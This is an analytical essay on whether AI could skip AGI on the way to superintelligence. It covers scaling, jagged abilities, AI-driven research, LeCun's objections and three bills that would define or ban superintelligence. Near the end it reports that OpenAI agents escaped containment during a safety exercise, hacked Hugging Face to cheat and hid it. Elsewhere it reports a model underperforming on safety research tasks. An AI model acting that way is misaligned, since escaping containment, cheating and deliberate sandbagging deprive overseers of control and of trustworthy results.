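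Many researchers shared his doubts about simply making models bigger. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think LLMs are the wrong starting point altogether. But the question was about scaling current approaches, so people who expected AGI after one more breakthrough could give the same answer as people who expected it to take a century. The results were also published in March 2025, before most of the progress that bears on the question.

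In November 2025, Sutskever forecast that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". A year later, they show little sign of petering out. METR's time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as their long-run average. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person, which is the best evidence against his claim about generalisation.

Other evidence still supports him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier versions but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. Epoch AI's tests showed a similar mismatch between the model's benchmark scores and the quality of its work. If models generalised as well as people do, models with higher scores would more reliably do better work.

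### How quickly can a system pass the human level?

Defenders of skipping AGI reply that the human level is just one point on a scale and that nothing would make a machine stop there. The record in board games supports them only partly. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 implied a lead of about 58 Elo points. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2, which implies a lead of about 120. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, and Deep Fritz ran on a much cheaper computer. Even so, nearly ten years after a machine first beat the champion in a match, chess programs had not shown a lead over people anywhere near 700 points.

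Progress in Go was much faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 to 1 in March 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 to 0. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so at some point in its three days of training it must have been about as good as a human champion. DeepMind had no reason to stop training there, and nobody would say that it had to build a human-level Go player first.

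The human level may matter more for LLMs, because they learn so much from people's writing. There is no obvious reason why a model trained only to imitate that writing would become much better than the best of it. Reinforcement learning can improve a model further where a computer can check the answers, so models should pass the human level sooner in mathematics than in fields where only people can judge the answers.

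### When the last weakness disappears

A jagged profile could also shorten the AGI stage, if a system's last weakness disappears when its other abilities are already far above the human level. Here are some invented dates for a system whose abilities each take two years to go from matching people to greatly exceeding them:

| Ability | Matches people | Greatly exceeds people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 | 2027 |
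| Programming | 2026 | 2028 |
| Research judgement | 2029 | 2031 |
| Learning on the job | 2031 | 2033 |

If both terms require all four abilities, AGI arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in 2033. The system's long lead in mathematics doesn't shorten the two-year gap, which depends only on how long the last ability takes to improve. If that improvement took ten years, superintelligence would arrive in 2041.

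If AGI requires all four abilities but superintelligence allows one exception, the system would reach both in 2031. If its learning on the job didn't match people's until 2035, it would reach superintelligence four years *before* AGI. So a system with a jagged profile can skip the AGI stage, but only if its last ability improves very quickly or the definition of superintelligence leaves that ability out.

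A system that could learn might improve its other abilities very quickly. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The US catalogue of occupations, O*NET, lists about a thousand. If each copy took two years to learn a different one and the copies then pooled their knowledge, a single system could do all of them after two years, even though no copy learned faster than a person. On this account, a human-level learner would become something close to a superintelligence without improving its own design.

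Sutskever agreed that such a system could bring very rapid economic growth, but he expects the world to slow that growth down. He also thinks companies would specialise, because a newcomer would struggle to catch up with one that had spent a fortune becoming excellent at litigation, for example. On the technical side, pooling the experience of a thousand copies would probably make catastrophic forgetting worse. The argument is therefore strongest if whoever solves continual learning also solves that problem.

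We may not be able to predict which weakness will be the last one AI overcomes before AGI. After a sudden AI advance in cryptography, Mowshowitz warns that AI will keep gaining abilities people hadn't considered. If so, a company could believe it was years from AGI when it was one training run away.

### Superhuman mathematics without AGI

Mathematics shows how far one ability can get ahead of the others. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,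 made with AI, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it.

These were research problems, so a success rate of 9 per cent is better than it sounds. No mathematician could make progress on 372 of them in so short a time. The comparison therefore holds for nearly the whole profession, and the difference in speed is enormous. "Greatly exceeds" is a fair description in this field, even though nobody has given people and models the same 4,000 problems under the same conditions.

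As Fletcher and Khan point out, Google's search engine has long been better than any person at recalling facts, and nobody called it AGI. Proving theorems seems different because it takes reasoning that people use for many other things. Among people, at least, someone exceptional at mathematics can usually write an adequate report. Chandra and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. Yet the same model completed only about a fifth of freelance projects to a professional standard.

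This evidence counts against both sides. It shows that LLMs can surpass the best people at difficult intellectual work without first reaching general human ability. But it also shows that reasoning at this level doesn't automatically bring the other abilities with it, because if it did, the gaps would have closed by now. As the critics say, someone still has to supply the missing abilities, unless the models can do it themselves.

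### Could AI build what is missing?

Good's 1965 argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research but poor at everything else could invent continual learning and add it to its successor. That could lead from a jagged model to a superintelligence without much human help, and people might never see an AGI in between.

The difficulty is that AI research requires judgement, which is one of the missing abilities. A researcher with poor judgement may not be able to invent good judgement. The company also has to trust its AI researcher to make an effort, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

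But an AI with poor judgement may still find better ways for models to learn. A computer can score each idea automatically by training a small model with it and checking how well the model learns something new. An AI could try a million ideas this way, even if most were bad. The human method of learning evolved through trial and error, without any judgement, but this took a very long time. An idea that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, where each experiment is expensive.

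In October 2026, Google DeepMind published some of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. The lab reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

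AI can write most of the code without greatly speeding up research. A project might need 40 days of programming, 20 days of deciding what to try, and 40 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI does all the programming instantly, the project takes 60 days instead of 100, so research goes only two thirds faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would also have to shorten the time spent deciding and waiting.

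On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts can be true. Suppose people's work raised a lab's index by 14 points one year but only 9 the next, because the easier improvements had run out. If AI contributed another 5 points in the second year, it would be a major factor in the gains, yet the index would rise no faster than before. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster overall.

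They are harder to reconcile on what caused the progress. In October DeepMind attributed an unusually good result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. If Kavukcuoglu had the same model in mind, he gave a different explanation. If he meant later work, things may have changed within weeks. The October report is better evidence of how much AI was helping at that time, because it included measurements, and an executive has reasons to make a lab's progress sound exciting.

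So AI now contributes to AI research, but DeepMind's figures don't show it taking over the parts that would let it fill the gaps in its own abilities. The figures weaken the reply as a description of 2026, but they are weaker evidence about 2028, especially if waiting and deciding begin to shrink as programming has.

### Skipping a stage and skipping a product

People who talk about skipping AGI often mix up two plans. A company could skip AGI as a product, by never selling one, or as a stage, by never having a system that is roughly as good as people at everything but not far better.

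The first is a business decision, and any company with enough money can make it. SSI might build an AGI, study it privately for two years and release only its superintelligent successor. To customers this would look like a straight shot, although the lab had gone through every stage. Sutskever seems to expect something like this. He and Patel were discussing a system that first learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman as a result, and when Patel asked for a forecast, Sutskever answered 5 to 20 years.

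A company could also skip AGI while still releasing products along the way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell each new model as they go. If their models stay jagged until the last weakness disappears, they could sell dozens of models before the first superintelligence, none of which qualifies as AGI.

The critics' argument is about AGI as a stage of development, so it isn't an objection to SSI's business plan. Patel raised a different problem with the plan. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. Sutskever had come to give this more weight over the previous year, because he thinks even most AI researchers can't imagine a system much more powerful than the ones they use. If a lab keeps its AGI private, only its staff learn from using it, and everyone else has to start learning by using the superintelligence.

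## The proposal to stop aiming at AGI

Some researchers want the whole field to drop AGI as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is a poor target because human intelligence, the usual model for it, isn't general. They propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which would learn new tasks quickly and eventually do them better than people. The best known of the four is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to work on a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs, because he considers LLMs a dead end.

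### Are people general?

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an educated adult can do many different things, or that people can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both ideas, using chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around, but left them bad at much else. On this view, we feel general only because we can't perceive the tasks that are beyond us.

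LeCun put it more bluntly on a podcast, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argues that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, because it is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

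Chess shows that people can be able to do something in principle but not in practice. Suppose a program examines 10 million positions before each move. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow the same instructions and play equally well, but at one position a minute, each move would take 19 years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

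The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Hassabis's better point is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. When people reach the limits of their own brains, they build tools, including the programs that beat Carlsen. AGI means AI with roughly human breadth, and that breadth exists whatever we call it, even if people aren't general in any absolute sense.

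### Three conditions for a useful goal

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and assessable. It must be possible in theory, it must really be general if its name says so, and there must be a clear way to measure progress towards it. They test seven quoted definitions and give one reason for rejecting each:

| Condition | Definitions that fail it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
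| Feasible | Legg–Hutter measure, DeepMind's levels | No finite system could perform well on so many tasks |
| Consistent | AGI score, Chollet's measure, a definition by Hassabis, OpenAI's definition | They cover only human or valuable tasks, so they aren't general |
| Assessable | OpenAI's definition | The list of tasks to test would keep growing |

OpenAI's definition appears twice, with a different fault each time.

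The four failures of consistency are mostly faults in the name, and would largely disappear if everyone said "human-level AI" instead of "AGI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection. They answer that the name matters because researchers who believe people are general will try to copy people and neglect useful tasks that no person can do. That is a reason to want a more ambitious goal, but it doesn't show that the old one is unclear.

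Their objection to the Legg–Hutter measure is weaker. The formula gives every agent a score, including agents that fail in most environments, so it works even if no agent masters all of them.

### The case for specialists

The argument for specialisation has five steps:

1. Every system has limited resources, such as energy and computing power.
2. No learning method is best for every problem, so doing better on one problem requires assumptions that suit it.
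3. A system that spreads its resources over more tasks has less for each, and over infinitely many tasks the share approaches zero.
4. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at them, if they require conflicting changes to its weights. Researchers call this negative transfer.
5. The best system for a task will therefore usually be a specialist, and competition will favour it, as evolution favours animals that suit their surroundings.

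Goldfeder and colleagues offer AlphaFold as evidence, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. They accept that methods relying on more computing power tend to beat methods relying on human expertise, but they think even the methods that rely on computing power work best when applied to one field.

The third step proves little about real systems, because they face a finite number of tasks, many of which overlap. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and wants AI for ten tasks. Each task requires 60 units for learning that all ten share, such as how to read, and 4 units for learning specific to that task. One general model learns the shared part only once, so it can learn all ten tasks with 60 + 10 × 4 = 100 units. Separate specialists would need 64 units each, so the lab could train only one. Now suppose the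 shared part needs 4 units and each task's own part needs 60. A general model would need 604 units and ten specialists would need 640, so sharing saves only about 6 per cent, and a little negative transfer could cancel that saving.

Protein folding and laundry resemble the second case. Law, programming and physics look more like the first, since all three involve reading, reasoning and writing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose model, did very well on unpublished physics calculations. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that many large models send each input to specialised parts of the network, which they count as specialisation. But if a general model counts as a team of specialists whenever it succeeds, it is hard to see what result could count against their argument.

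### A goal based on learning speed

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly it learns. Like Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old, it needn't know a profession in advance. The proposal is therefore less opposed to generality than it sounds, because even a system that may later specialize has to start out able to learn at least as wide a range of tasks as people can.

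The answers to the five questions are incomplete. The definition covers any human task, but the paper's abstract mentions only important ones. For tasks beyond human ability, the definition requires "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues don't define, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. They also don't weight the tasks. In chess, "humans" could mean beginners or Magnus Carlsen, and any lead over them is enough, however small. If nobody can do a task, there is no human performance to compare with.

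We can test learning speed, but we have to choose a unit. AlphaGo Zero learned Go faster than people do if we count days, but more slowly if we count games. A system that had already practised a task without the testers' knowledge would also seem to learn it at once. Chollet's formula corrects for what a learner already knows, but the SAI measure doesn't.

SAI also has the fault that Goldfeder and colleagues found in OpenAI's definition, because testers would need the same ever-growing list of tasks to show that a system can learn *any* human task. They could test a sample instead, but so could anyone applying OpenAI's definition. SAI gives researchers a clearer idea of what to measure, but not of when they have reached the goal. LeCun doesn't always use the new name. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he prefers "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes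 nothing about human intelligence.

### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun and Hassabis agree more about whether LLMs lead to human-level AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in separate remarks at Davos in January, both said LLMs were not the path to it. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI.

LeCun's reasons start from the difference between text and video. To predict the next fragment of text, an LLM assigns a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 fragments in its vocabulary. There are 2^4096 possible black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, a number with more than 1,200 digits, so no model can list a probability for each possible next video frame. Many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, also can't be predicted from earlier frames.

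His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the network turns its input into a summary that leaves out unpredictable details, and another part predicts the next summary. Physicists do something similar with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which gives a gas's pressure from its volume, amount and temperature without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is that the network can learn to produce the same summary for every input, which makes prediction easy but useless.

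LeCun wants to use such predictions to build a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the resulting state. A system with a good world model could plan in a new situation by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best. He argues that a pure LLM writes one fragment of text after another without searching for the best answer. He accepts that some newer systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick one, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search.

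He also argues that errors build up. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps all go right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

An agent that makes one error per thousand steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. But the formula leaves out error correction. An agent that repaired 99 per cent of its errors would complete 10,000 steps about 90 per cent of the time. METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours suggest that models now repair many of their own mistakes.

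The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute LeCun's main claim. In Seoul that October, he said that LLMs do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). "Predictable" doesn't describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis well, but his argument requires only that proofs consist of symbols and follow exact rules.

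GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder for LeCun to dismiss. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. ARC-AGI-3's games test something close to that, and ARC Prize describes the notation Astra invented for them as "compact symbolic world models". An LLM had therefore built a model of an unfamiliar world and planned with it. But that world was a small grid, and LeCun's objection is mainly about the physical world.

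### Language models in control of robots

Robots offer a more direct test. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models from several companies control of simulated and real robots. When models directed a simulated arm themselves, they succeeded at tasks such as putting a plate on a stove between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. No model got a fallen humanoid to stand up, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. Real-time control would require about 83 commands a second, but models without step-by-step reasoning produced fewer than one every two seconds.

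Models did much better when a separate neural network, trained to control the robot, handled the movements. With a four-legged robot that accepted commands such as "forward" and "turn", Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks, including finding its way through a maze. But on the arm tasks, the trained controller usually did better alone than with a language model supervising it. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the controller couldn't do by itself.

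These results fit LeCun's view that knowing about the world through text is different from knowing how to act in it. But newer models improved, partly because they learned more from their failed attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) later had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. After some practice, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and the results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Still, a 61 per cent success rate suggests that "dead end" is too strong.

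Like Sutskever, LeCun points to how quickly teenagers learn to drive, and he adds that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. But teenagers have already spent years watching how objects move. LeCun himself describes eight-month-old babies throwing toys off a highchair to see whether they fall, which is a kind of training. His explanation may be right, but it supports training AI on more than text, which developers can do without giving up language models.

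### Six traps and three recommendations

SAI would replace one central goal with another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't want the field to have a single "north-star" goal at all. They name six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

1. Illusion of Consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal.
2. Supercharging Bad Science: a vague goal makes it hard to know what an experiment is testing or what result would count against a claim.
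3. Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what is desirable as purely technical. The Legg–Hutter measure is one of their examples.
4. Goal Lottery: money, luck or convenient hardware determines the goal, whatever its merits.
5. Generality Debt: researchers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it should be able to do. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning.
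6. Normalized Exclusion: people whom the technology will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing those goals. For example, the field could divide its computing power more evenly among different approaches.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates the first trap, since the companies agreed on a word and then spent years replacing its definition. But most of the traps also exist where nobody mentions AGI. Researchers chase top scores on narrow benchmarks too, and funding shapes goals in every science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes these problems worse. They give examples but don't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so it is hard to tell how much would improve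 if people stopped using the word.

They also consider the view that AGI only needs a better definition. They concede that a careful definition, such as DeepMind's levels, can avoid some of the traps, but reply that the word has too much cultural weight for a careful definition to overcome. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is even less specific than AGI, because two people who disagree about a minimum-wage law can both sincerely want to benefit human beings.

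SAI falls into at least two of the traps. It depends on which tasks are useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues set aside that question about values as largely separate from their argument. Setting it aside is an example of Presuming Value-Neutrality, and postponing the decision adds to the Generality Debt. The two papers agree, however, that AI research has become too uniform.

### Naming the milestone

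Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the differences hardly mattered, and it seemed possible that a system would meet every definition at about the same time. But AI's abilities have turned out so uneven that today's models meet some definitions and fall well short of others. People may therefore use the term for anything from a model that already exists to AI that could run civilisation alone.

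Toner therefore says that people who expect AI to change the world suddenly should name the milestone they have in mind. Her examples include AI research that needs no people, AI as adaptable as people, AI that can survive without human help, and AI that deserves moral consideration.

Some of these milestones are much clearer than others. Progress toward fully automated research could be measured, for example, by DeepMind's figure for the share of code changes that still need a person. "As adaptable as people" raises the same questions as SAI, and nobody knows how to test for moral status. But naming even an unclear milestone helps listeners know which argument they are having. Forecasts about job losses need different evidence from forecasts about machine consciousness, and calling them both forecasts about AGI hides that.

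She still finds "superintelligence" useful for saying that AI could go far beyond its present level. The term is also vague, but what it describes is further away. She still recommends adding vivid examples, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. A commenter on her essay thought misleading definitions of superintelligence were already spreading. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post about the essay, argues that superintelligence may not be far away in some domains.

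### A vague destination can still give a direction

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares aiming at AGI to making a long drive to the Bay Area. A driver who is far away knows which way to go without having chosen a city. Simple geometry supports this. San Francisco and San Jose are about 70 kilometres apart. From 4,000 kilometres away, their directions differ by at most one degree, so a driver heading for either takes the same road. From a point 70 kilometres from both, the directions differ by 60 degrees, and the driver has to choose.

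*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* similarly compares AGI to a holiday in New York, and treats disagreement about the destination as a sign that we are getting close. A commenter objected that AGI is too underspecified for anyone to estimate its probability, and compared it to the Second Coming. The objection is fair, because people can also disagree about a destination that is far away or doesn't exist. Test results are better evidence of how close AGI is than disagreement about what the term means.

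Irving's comparison answers part of the north-star critique. A vague goal can be useful for years, and "more general than a chess program" was a good enough direction when Goertzel and Legg were looking for a book title. But a vague goal is useful only if its different interpretations point research in roughly the same direction. LeCun disagrees with the companies building LLMs about the method as well as the goal, since he thinks their approach won't achieve anything that people call AGI.

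The same reasoning applies to superintelligence in each domain separately. For running a country or raising a child, superintelligence may still be distant enough to give a direction. In mathematics, AI is already somewhere close to it, so a company can no longer decide what to build next by aiming for "far better than people". It has to choose between a model that proves more theorems, one that finds proofs people can understand, and one that generates better questions.

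## Three bills that define superintelligence in law

A judge enforcing a ban on superintelligence must decide whether the defendant built one, so the law needs an exact definition, even though researchers can work towards superintelligence for years without one. Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed such bans in September 2026, each with its own definition. A Senate bill from a year earlier defines superintelligence so that officials can watch for it.

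### Hawley and Blumenthal: three conditions, all required

The earlier bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. Under its definition, AI is superintelligent if it has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of these characteristics:

1. It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
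2. It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning.
3. It can enable a device or software to "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

A system that could rewrite its own code but was good only at programming would fail the second condition. That condition is still much easier to meet than Bostrom's standard, because he required a superintelligence to *greatly exceed* people and the bill requires it only to match them. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make the third condition easier to meet than it looks.

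The wording does help with the problem that a model's score can depend heavily on its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Each condition concerns what the AI can *enable* software to do, so a model that met all three in a good harness would presumably count, even if it failed in a poor one.

The vague words matter little because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. Developers of any AI trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would draft options for preventing or managing this, including nationalisation. If officials misapplied the definition, Congress would get a misleading report, but nobody would be imprisoned as a result. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become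 law.

### Sanders and Casar: a definition that changed in three weeks

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't out yet. Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines AI as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders's office described the plan differently the same day. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes its statement about systems that "surpass human intelligence".

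Reports on the bill that the two introduced on 23 September describe a higher standard than the summary does. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), uses "exceeds human cognitive ability" where the summary uses "match or exceed". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the system must beat people in *most* domains or tasks, not just a broad range.

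These differences could decide a case. Suppose a court considers 100 tasks, and an AI is better than people at 45, equal to them at 10 and worse at 45. The summary covers this AI because it matches or exceeds people at 55 tasks, which is a majority and surely a broad range, but the later definition doesn't because it exceeds them at only 45. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the AI with, although the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

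The bill would also pause work on any AI trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Engineers can estimate this number well with a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold for the pause but below the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A court could apply either threshold easily, but neither measures ability. Nobody thinks Llama 3, which dates from 2024, is superintelligent, and a better training method could produce a much stronger model with fewer operations.

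The Senate version is S. 5493. The Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both American bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar is already planning a narrower bill for the next Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes his hope for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement.

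### The British bill: power over the state

The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country. The draft lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. The bill reached Parliament in September 2026 but has not become law.

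This definition is based on consequences. It uses four institutions in place of "humans" and has no list of tasks to weight. A program that could disable the army's communications would qualify even if it couldn't write a letter, but one that far surpassed every mathematician might not qualify.

Prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for such a system to exist. The draft names four "precursor skills":

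- breaking into computer networks
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

Each skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, with humans involved only nominally or carrying out the AI's instructions. Work designed to produce a "material" improvement in one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

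An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. If one version of a model can break into 20 of 100 test networks and the next can break into 35, experts might still disagree about whether the increase is meaningful. An increase from 1 to 4 networks might also be material, even if neither version could threaten a country. Developers who improved a skill by accident could also be guilty if they were reckless. The court would presume that there had been a substantial risk, then ask whether the developers had ignored it or gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

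The draft also makes automated AI research an offence, and defines it more exactly than the American bill does. AI acts with "material autonomy" if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. An engineer could let AI write all the code for an experiment the engineer had designed, but would probably commit a crime by leaving an agent to choose and run its own experiments overnight. The American bill covers any AI with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A model that made research ten times faster would fall under it even if a person approved every step.

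### A chess engine, a current model and an expert-level AGI

The table applies the definitions to three kinds of system to show where the definitions differ. The last column covers a hypothetical AGI that is as good as a competent specialist at every intellectual task, including learning a new job, but no better.

| Definition | Chess engine | Leading model of late 2026 | Expert-level AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
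| Hawley–Blumenthal: all three conditions | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Sanders–Casar summary: matches people across a broad range | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported: exceeds people in most domains or tasks | No | Depends on which people | Yes for average adults, no for specialists |
| Sanders–Casar: could disempower humanity | No | Probably not | Depends on a forecast |
| British draft: could render the state ineffective | No | Probably not | Depends on a forecast |

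The chess engine is the only easy case. It beats every human player, but chess is one domain, and skill at chess doesn't help anyone defeat an army.

A judge would have to decide whether the current model qualifies. A prosecutor relying on the summary could cite research mathematics, physics calculations and programming as evidence of a broad range. The defence could cite the models' failures on Epoch AI's own work. Both would be right about the evidence but would disagree about what counts as a broad range. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would be harder to meet because it also requires the AI to work *effectively* on open-ended objectives, where current models are weakest.

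For the expert-level AGI, the forecast depends on how many copies are running. Governments regularly deal with individual expert hackers. But if one expert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a military network, and 10,000 copies each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The copies might all fail for the same reason, which would make the chance much lower. So if two companies ran the same model, only the one with more computers might have a superintelligence under the British definition.

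### Would the American bill ban existing AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that S. 5493 would outlaw AI that people already use. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so those models seem to be illegal under their bill.

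A press release isn't part of the law, and a court could decide that "automate" means doing the whole job. People were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes in October, so its models wouldn't meet that standard. "Greatly accelerate" is harder to define. Schlangen cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they had earlier on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI helped with the research. DeepMind found no significant speed-up. If doubling counts as "greatly", the clause could ban Anthropic's models and allow Google's.

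Some of the other characteristics leave less room for argument. They include hacking into computers and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacity to deceive people. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A court would probably struggle to find that those agents lacked either capacity.

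Casar replied to the general worry by saying that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This doesn't address Schlangen's objection, which concerns the leading models. The sponsors' summary offers a better reply, because it says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ability, although a strict reading of the ban on possession would make it a crime to have the model in the meantime. Removing a model's ability to deceive may also be impossible without removing much else, such as its ability to write a convincing villain.

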